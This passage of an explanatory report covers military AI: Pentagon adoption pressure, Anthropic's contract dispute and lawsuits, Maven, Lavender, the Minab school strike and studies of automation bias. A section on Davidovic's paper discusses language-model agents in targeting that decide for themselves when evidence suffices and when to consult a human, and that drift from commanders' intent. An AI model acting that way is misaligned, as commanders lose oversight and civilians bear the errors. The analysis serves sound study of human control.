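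Hegseth has ordered that the newest commercial AI models be in use within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute, and he lists testing and certification among the "blockers". Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, covers AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Hegseth wants them for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Decision support implies that a person approves the result, but the kill chain includes the strike, and Hegseth did not specify which steps a person must approve. The Pentagon's separate directive on autonomous weapons addresses that. The memorandum is therefore good evidence of pressure to move faster, but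 much weaker evidence that the Pentagon has decided to give up human control.

### Anthropic's refusal

Hegseth also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract within 180 days. This conflicted with the terms of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for them allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), his department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

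Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

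The government's main reason was about authority. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would have a veto over his department. Todd Blanche, for the Justice Department, later wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and Hegseth's department, "not a tech company", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported.

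Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, also argued on security grounds that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and denied having any remote "kill switch".

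Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits. The California judge later remarked that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally found the company to be a supply-chain risk. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and set a 180-day limit for removing Claude from its systems.

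Anthropic sued in two courts under two different laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader 2018 law. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the law covers this whatever the company's motives. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement supplier would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

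The exclusion under the 2018 law was still in force at the start of December 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

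Other companies seem to have been more accommodating. Hegseth told Anthropic that none of the department's many other vendors had raised such concerns. "Any lawful use" was to become standard in every supplier's contract, but his remark does not establish what terms each of them signed. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes plans that January to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, on the department's classified and unclassified networks. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

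The dispute is about who should enforce limits on the military's use of Claude, not whether Claude would choose whom to kill. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the banned purposes. Someone can want people to approve every strike and still think that officers, rather than a software company, should enforce that rule. Anthropic's ban was only a promise in a contract, because the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor stop a forbidden use. Without that promise, the limits on autonomous weapons come from the law and the department's own rules, which it can rewrite.

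### Which pressures mattered?

Jamming is the best-supported explanation for the move toward autonomous drones in Ukraine and Russia. It explains why engineers moved navigation and then terminal guidance onto the drone, and why a drone might have no antenna at all. This doesn't fit well with the argument that competition leads armies to remove people because people are slow. Here they remove the pilot because jamming cuts the pilot's link to the drone. A Ukrainian commander facing plenty of Russian jammers would have the same reason to want a drone that finds its own target even if Russia had no AI, or promised to keep people in control of its own weapons.

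Most of the evidence for rivalry comes from what officials say. Ukraine's defence minister said "we must outperform Russia in every technological cycle", and the ministry gave competition as a reason for opening its data. That probably speeds up development. Yet Dasdan, who sympathises with the competition argument, doesn't claim that both armies would be better off if neither used such drones, because a mutual limit might favour one side. If it did, the war wouldn't be a prisoner's dilemma, and one or both sides might simply want the weapon.

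Rivalry is more explicit in the American strategy, where Hegseth justifies nearly everything by the need to stay ahead of adversaries. This shows that a government can act on the belief that speed wins, but not that the belief is true. Hegseth doesn't name a rival country in the published memorandum or claim that one has taken people out of its decisions.

A shortage of soldiers could plausibly push armed forces toward autonomy, but the evidence is indirect. Ukraine's ministry lists lower risk to personnel among its aims, and a crew that doesn't have to steer each drone could launch many more. Dasdan only conjectures that heavy casualties and recruitment problems are linked to autonomy.

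Minicomputers are cheap enough to make autonomy affordable, and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the Nvidia model, which is not sold in Russia, is available through resale markets. But these armies use millions of drones. At $300 each, minicomputers for all 4.5 million drones that Ukraine was expected to build in 2025 would have cost $1.35 billion, which is a reason to keep using pilots wherever the radio works.

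Domestic politics explains much of the Anthropic dispute. Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke", and the California court found that officials wanted to make a public example of it. The appeals court disagreed about the motive, at least for the exclusion it reviewed, and attributed that exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Neither explanation involves pressure to keep up with a foreign army that decides faster.

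Suppliers also competed with each other. A company that refuses a military use can lose the work to one that accepts it, much as a state that keeps human approval can lose to one that doesn't. Because the department had other vendors, the government could more easily punish Anthropic for refusing.

### What would count against the competition argument?

No evidence could count against the argument if every new autonomous weapon confirms it and every case of restraint only means that delegation hasn't happened yet. Dasdan names some observations that would count against a similar argument about AI development in general, such as a voluntary pause of at least a year that the major developers join and others can verify, but military cases need their own tests.

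One test is whether an army with software that can choose targets well still has pilots choose them whenever a radio or cable link allows. If it does, lost links drive delegation, and armies prefer human control when they can have it. The war in Ukraine has looked more like this so far, but that may be only because the software isn't good enough yet. Similarly, Kokhanovskyy's decision not to repeat the Bakhmut test might reflect restraint or a disappointing result.

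A state that kept human approval for years after its rival dropped it, and fought no worse, would be stronger evidence against the argument. The strongest evidence for it would be an army that could reliably reach the people who approve strikes but stopped asking them because the enemy's machines were faster. Neither Bakhmut nor Zaporizhzhia is such a case.

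## How does AI help choose targets, and what is left for people to decide?

Most AI that armed forces use in targeting is decision support. How much the person who approves a strike still decides depends on how the list of targets was made, how long it is, and how much time the army allows for each name or building on it.

### From sensor to strike order in Maven

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main targeting software. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon started in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google left the project in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data company, took over.

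According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images for objects such as vehicles and mark each one with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts are supposed to check the labels. The user then selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, taking account of distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

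A language model lets analysts ask questions about the data in ordinary English, suggests courses of action and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. During the war against Iran this model was Claude, the subject of Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast, and that language models had then made it another five times as fast.

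*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) provides the best-known measure of Maven's effect. With about 20 people in its targeting cell, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. But the corps did this in exercises, and Probasco gives no error rates, so the comparison is much better evidence about staffing than about the quality of the targets. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

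Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. That is less than two minutes of analysis an hour. If software did all the gathering, an analyst could spend the full hour thinking about one target, or give 33 targets the same two minutes each as before. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", partly because people can validate the labels. This is possible if commanders use some of the saved time for analysis, but the software does not require them to.

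According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times later cited, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are more than two years old, and the models may have improved since then.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that the soldiers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Better detection would not have helped, because Maven had correctly detected a vehicle and the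 mistake was treating it as a threat.

Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes Maven aided, so it is hard to credit or blame the software for any change. Outsiders can rarely link a particular death to it. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* identifies Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who died in an American strike in Iraq in 2024, as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI assistance.

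### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used two systems in Gaza. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends places to bomb, while Lavender produces lists of names. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* cites investigative reporting that Gospel's recommendations included the homes of junior operatives, and that no team of analysts could have produced as many.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army trained the system on data about known militants, and it then rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. The resulting list held about 37,000 people at its peak. Officers said they spent around 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was male, although the army had checked a sample and found that about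 10 per cent of the names were wrong.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must verify each target independently.

At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. An error rate of 10 per cent would leave 3,700 people wrongly on the list. *Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, uses the 20-second reviews as an example of nominal control. But *What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), considers the reports of seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect". It attributes the results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted, relying on a later Washington Post investigation.

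An invented example shows how much such a threshold can matter. Suppose 1,000 people score above 90, and 950 of them are fighters. Another 2,000 score between 70 and 90, and 1,500 of those are fighters. With a cut-off at 90, the list includes 50 civilians. If a commander lowers it to 70, the list grows to 3,000 names and includes 550 civilians, although the software hasn't changed. The share of wrong names that a reviewing officer has to catch rises from one in 20 to almost one in five.

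The two accounts could both be true, since an army could set a low threshold and also rush its reviews. It is well established that both systems contributed to Israeli targeting in Gaza, but the review times and the error rate come from unnamed officers, and the military disputes their description of what Lavender does.

### The opening of the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which according to CSIS is ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

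Shoker and Dorsey count more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. They also report that the United States credits its AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day, though that rate may describe only the first days. If it held throughout, American forces struck about one target for every three the software produced, and people were still rejecting or postponing many of them.

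Claude's role is less clear. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but Defense One (2026) describes Claude as one part of the larger Maven system. Public accounts don't separate the targets Claude suggested from those that came from computer vision or older lists.

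### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Marijan writes that at least 157 people died, most of them students. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175, and Iranian state media 182. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault.

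The intended target was a Revolutionary Guard base next to the school. Satellite images from 2013 show the base and the school sharing one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, and an image from December 2025 shows people playing in the yard. An American analyst had flagged the changes in 2019. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, the note went unseen, and the military's systems did not exchange data.

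Commanders also had a more general warning. Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, retells a CNN report that two American target databases marked information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets quickly, so analysts first updated the ones that most threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries, some of them ten years old, were not updated, but senior commanders approved them anyway. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, quotes CNN's sources as saying the commanders did so for "expediency".

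People overrode a correct warning from the databases, so this isn't automation bias as psychologists usually describe it. The commanders had the authority to wait and knew the information was old. They were short of time, but the United States and Israel had chosen the day the war began.

People initially speculated that AI was to blame for the school strike. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that sources blamed people, and later reporting has also pointed to outdated intelligence. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role, so it remains unclear whether Maven or Claude recommended the site or moved it up a list. An outdated database entry could just as easily have misled a planner working without AI. AI may still have contributed indirectly, since striking 1,000 targets in a day requires up-to-date entries for all of them.

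The official findings might settle this, but by mid-July 2026 the Pentagon had not released them. An independent investigator submitted a report to Central Command in April. Central Command had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. One American official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review and that the failures went back years. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found no final account of it. President Trump said he doubted that a conclusive report was possible.

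### What would a careful review cost?

Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes, a figure chosen for illustration, to compare a target with recent images and other intelligence. Reviewing 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. To finish in one day, an army would need about 21 reviewers working at any given time, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts.

| Time per target | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 targets | People on eight-hour shifts |
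|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 250 |

A military that once put more than 2,000 people into a single targeting cell could find 63 reviewers, or even 250, so the depth of review is partly a staffing choice. During 2025 the Pentagon cut staff at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which works on reducing civilian harm, from roughly 40 people to nine, according to Shoker and Dorsey. The Pentagon also reported that an AI assistant cut the time needed to check information about civilian surroundings by 97 per cent in an Army exercise, but nobody has independently verified this. If the same reduction applied to the whole half-hour review, it would take 54 seconds, and the Pentagon could again choose between more thorough checks and fewer people.

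Extra reviewers can't remove every time limit. A single commander who must approve all 1,000 strikes in 24 hours has 86 seconds for each, even without sleep, no matter how many analysts worked on the list. A mobile rocket launcher may also drive off during a half-hour check. But buildings don't move, so American analysts could have reviewed the Minab site at any time in the months before the war. Someone who looked at the December image would probably have noticed the playground.

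Reviewers also get tired. In *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026), Laurent Gisel, a legal expert at the International Committee of the Red Cross, says people tend to trust systems more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as most soldiers in a war are.

The law allows for time pressure, since it requires only the precautions that are feasible in the circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army can't use this allowance if it created the pressure itself by choosing a faster method. On that reading, a crew facing an incoming missile may have an excuse for a hasty check, but planners who can choose when to attack a fixed building do not. Shoker and Dorsey add that the legal standard can rise when technology makes further precautions possible.

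### More targets, all of them lawful

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), drawing on an article written with Yuval Shany, describes a problem that would remain even with perfect review. The law of war doesn't oblige armies to attack every lawful target, and in practice they leave many alone, for moral or tactical reasons or because they lack the capacity to attack them all. AI partly removes the limit on capacity, so they can attack more of these targets.

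In one example, a human-led process identifies 100 lawful targets a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. The law generally requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain for each attack separately. If each strike killed one civilian on average, and the military gain justified it every time, civilian deaths would rise from 100 to 18,250 a year without any attack violating that requirement.

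This can happen only if the army's strikes were limited by how many targets it could find, and if it wants to strike most of what it finds. An army with 2,000 missiles can't strike every target on a list of 18,250. Shereshevsky and Shany worry most about conflicts between deeply hostile parties, where moral and practical reasons for restraint carry less weight.

Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether an intense urban war between bitter enemies would be less destructive without AI. Shoker and Dorsey report that the war in Gaza damaged or destroyed over 80 per cent of the buildings, but nobody can observe the same war without Gospel and Lavender. They also cite a reported average of 300 civilian deaths a day during the "shock and awe" campaign in Iraq in 2003, long before Maven. Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days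 of the 2026 war, or about 42 a day. Armed forces can kill civilians on a large scale without modern AI, but the wars in Iraq and Iran differ too much for the comparison to measure AI's effect.

As one remedy, Shereshevsky and Shany consider presuming an AI-assisted strike unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. They also consider allowing such harm only when the target is of high value. Someone would have to define high value, and Shereshevsky acknowledges that a defender might respond by moving more of its soldiers among civilians.

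### Agents that choose the evidence

According to CSIS, a person using Maven still moves each target from one step to the next. AI agents could take over many of those steps, but Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that using agents built on language models this way in lethal operations cannot be justified under present conditions. The paper focuses mainly on data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors and sources into one picture.

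Such an agent receives a goal in plain language, plans steps, carries them out with software tools, checks the results and repeats this until it reaches the goal. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one. Older software could filter data only for goals that somebody had programmed or trained it for. An agent could find that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, then say which truck the hostage is probably on and why.

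An AI agent built on a language model takes decisions away from people, including when it has enough evidence and when to consult a human. It also draws on earlier missions. If tree shade once altered the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, the agent may accept a less confident match next time, without anyone telling it to. Engineers can write a rule about when it must ask a person, but the language model interprets that rule.

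Davidovic sets a modest minimum for human control: someone's judgment must help explain why forces struck one target and not another. That explanation usually lies in the intelligence. Davidovic compares the officer who gives final approval to a prosecutor who relies on the police. The police say that a suspect was nearby and owned the right type of gun, but don't mention a video that shows the suspect elsewhere. The prosecutor freely decides to bring charges, but what the police left out mainly explains the wrongful charge.

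People exercise judgment when they design and test the agent, but Davidovic argues that an agent which sets its own sub-goals and changes its plans can end up too far from anything its designers or commanders intended. Davidovic also doubts that anyone supervising the agent live could follow so many decisions without a second AI system to monitor it. The supervisor would then be judging whether the agent works properly instead of judging the target.

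The prosecutor comparison doesn't fully support Davidovic's point, because commanders have always relied on evidence that others selected. Staff officers leave out nearly everything they read. In Minab, the 2019 note didn't reach the people who needed it, and no public evidence suggests that an agent filtered it out. Agents do change who selects the evidence. An investigator can question a staff officer about an omission and hold that officer responsible, but neither works well with a language model.

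People who expect AI to make targeting more accurate can also cite Minab. An AI agent that searched every database might have found the note and shown it to a commander, and the outcome would then have depended more on the commander's judgment. CSIS makes a similar case for Maven, in which software gathers scattered data and people spend their time assessing it. Shereshevsky also accepts that AI may help armies tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, but wants evidence on whether it does. Shoker and Dorsey find little public evidence so far that AI systematically reduces civilian casualties.

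Good evidence of accuracy would answer only part of Davidovic's argument. People want human judgment in targeting for reasons including safety, clear responsibility and respect for human dignity. An agent that made fewer mistakes than analysts would satisfy someone who cares only about safety, but a court still wouldn't know whom to hold responsible for the mistakes that remained.

It is unclear how far armed forces already use such agents. Davidovic's main model is Lattice, a battle-management platform from the arms company Anduril, and there is no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. But Maven includes a tool that gives users interactive assistants, and the Pentagon has offered a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

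Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Davidovic considers even a narrower ban on language-model agents unrealistic, and wants governments to stop treating a final human signature as a main safeguard. The paper recommends tougher testing, limits on how far human judgment may be removed from the outcome, and some controls that work without a language model interpreting them. In the hostage case, for example, ordinary code could stop the agent from recommending a strike on any of the trucks until an analyst had opened the camera footage.

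## Do people trust a machine's target advice too much?

Making an analyst open the camera footage helps only if the analyst is willing to disagree with the software. Legal and ethical writers often assume that automation bias will make people defer to it, but psychologists have also documented algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm's advice. For years hardly anyone tested either tendency on military tasks. The experiments run since then support the fear of blind deference less than many critics expected, but none of them closely resembles the work of approving real strikes.

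### Friendly or enemy?

The largest experiment is in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It had about 9,000 participants, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only city dwellers.

Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as tail shape. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds, and the picture hid some of the features. After the participant answered, a "team member", either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, usually offered an identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch.

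Horowitz and Kahn described some of these advisers as extensively tested and trained and others as still in testing and training. They also randomised whether the advice was correct, so both kinds of adviser were right only about half the time.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn then asked how switching after AI advice varied with a person's background in AI, which they measured through knowledge, familiarity and experience. Their model gives these probabilities of switching:

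| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. People with no background in AI are wary of it, those who have read a few articles and used a chatbot trust it too readily, and experts know where it tends to fail.

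The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it looks, because it counts every switch, including those where a participant used the advice well by changing a wrong answer to a right one. The right-hand end is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the combined index, which runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions correctly. But there is some direct evidence that background helps. Among participants who had done badly during practice, those with more background made better use of the algorithm's corrections, and their accuracy rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

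Less skilled participants were also more likely to switch after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice.

People followed a well-tested human analyst more often than any other adviser, so they did not simply prefer machines. When the adviser was still in training, though, they followed the algorithm more often than the human.

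### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. To measure automation bias, they counted how often participants switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. They counted only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the answer.

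| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Modelled share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last two rows describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, so it couldn't mislead anyone in those. Dividing the cadets' 20 switches by the other 258 or so rounds gives 7.8 per cent, close to the 8.3 per cent that Kahn and colleagues get after adjusting for differences between the groups. The same calculation for civilians gives 18.0 per cent. The higher pair of rates measures how often people switch when the advice is bad. Its margins of error are fairly wide, from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians.

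On either measure, wrong advice misled cadets less than half as often. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training, which includes courses on AI, probably helps, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets had a stronger background in AI, but in the statistical model neither that background nor accuracy in practice predicted who would follow wrong advice. However, a model that fits a straight line could miss a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn found.

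Other differences might explain part of the gap. The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 whom the course director emailed, and they took the survey in 2025. The civilians came from nine countries and took it in 2022, when fewer people had used a chatbot. Three years of news about AI mistakes could well change how people treat AI advice, even if, as Kahn and colleagues point out, recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, whereas the civilians clearly tended to agree.

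Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible in a real unit, although it would mean trusting whoever did the testing. In the experiment, however, the description had no connection with the adviser's accuracy.

### Did they reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Both percentages appear much too high given the trial counts.

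According to the paper's text, the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 civilians played five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 1,560 easy rounds should have included AI advice. The paper has 1,592. The same calculation for cadets gives 524, and the paper has 516. Both totals are close to the full number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the analysis cannot have left out the rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant.

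Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would therefore have been counted as rejecting correct advice. The figures fit this reading. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, the 229 supposed rejections make up 89 per cent of them. For civilians the share is about 90 per cent. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice, so their first answers were probably already right in most of those rounds.

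As a rough adjustment, if cadets' first answers were also right 77 per cent of the time in the easy rounds, correct advice contradicted them only about 59 times. They would then have switched about 29 times and refused about 30. So they may have rejected roughly half of the good corrections, but with numbers this small the true share could be a good deal higher or lower. It remains unclear how much algorithm aversion these cadets showed, or whether they showed less than civilians. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

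### Approving a strike

Identifying an aircraft is very different from deciding whether to bomb a building with families inside. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to that decision in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, for which they built a detailed replica of a military targeting decision-support system and ran two experiments with it. Their project description, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (2025), had left open whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective or prefer human analysts because it is unclear who is accountable for a machine's mistakes.

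Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), such explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

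The result matters partly because the participants came from the armed forces that face the best-known allegations of rubber-stamping, involving 20-second reviews of names from Lavender. But comparing responses to an officer and to the system measures only relative trust. If, hypothetically, people approved 60 per cent of strikes recommended by an officer and 50 per cent of those recommended by the system, they trusted the system less, but 50 per cent might still be far too many. To find out whether people catch bad recommendations, researchers would also need to know which ones were bad.

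This reluctance also may not have been a mistake. Officers have good reason to hesitate when they can't see why a system chose a house and they expect a strike to kill many civilians. More detail removed the gap, which suggests that participants objected less to the machine than to being unable to examine its reasons.

Explanations can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were simplistic or hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI. The designs that worked best got users to check the output themselves. An explanation that leads officers to approve more strikes is an improvement only if the additional strikes are lawful.

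### Labels on a gunner's screen

Participants in an Australian experiment ignored the machine altogether. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play a gunner using a remote weapon to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past the soldiers. The stranger carried a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. Trainees could click a mouse to fire, but only if they positively identified hostile intent.

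Some clips had boxes and labels like those that object-recognition software draws, and the labels were sometimes wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trust their own eyes over a new tool. The researchers had also told the trainees that labels could be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore the labels completely.

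Trainees made many mistakes that correct labels could have prevented. In one set of clips, they did far worse when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. If the statistical model is an ordinary logit, its estimates for the sharper footage imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when he had a rifle but only 29 per cent when he had a camera, so they usually shot a man they should have spared. A person who resists the machine's advice is therefore not necessarily judging well. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the labels, but it would probably have detected one large enough to fix this problem.

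### What officers say about trust

Senior officers influence which systems their subordinates use, and surveys have asked some of them what would make them trust AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, which describes imaginary systems with randomly varied features and measures how much each feature affects people's answers. In a summary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he says he varied nine features, covering how the armed forces use a system, what results it has and who oversees it.

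The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when people kept some control over it and when there was international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, and Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

Officers' opinions about hypothetical systems may not predict what they do in a war. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warned that officers who approve the use of these technologies don't always trust them, and called this a serious problem. An officer might tell a researcher that a system is unreliable and still approve its recommendations because everyone else at headquarters does. Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust AI "by proxy", after watching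 others use it, and that commanders set the culture their subordinates follow.

### A thousand recommendations

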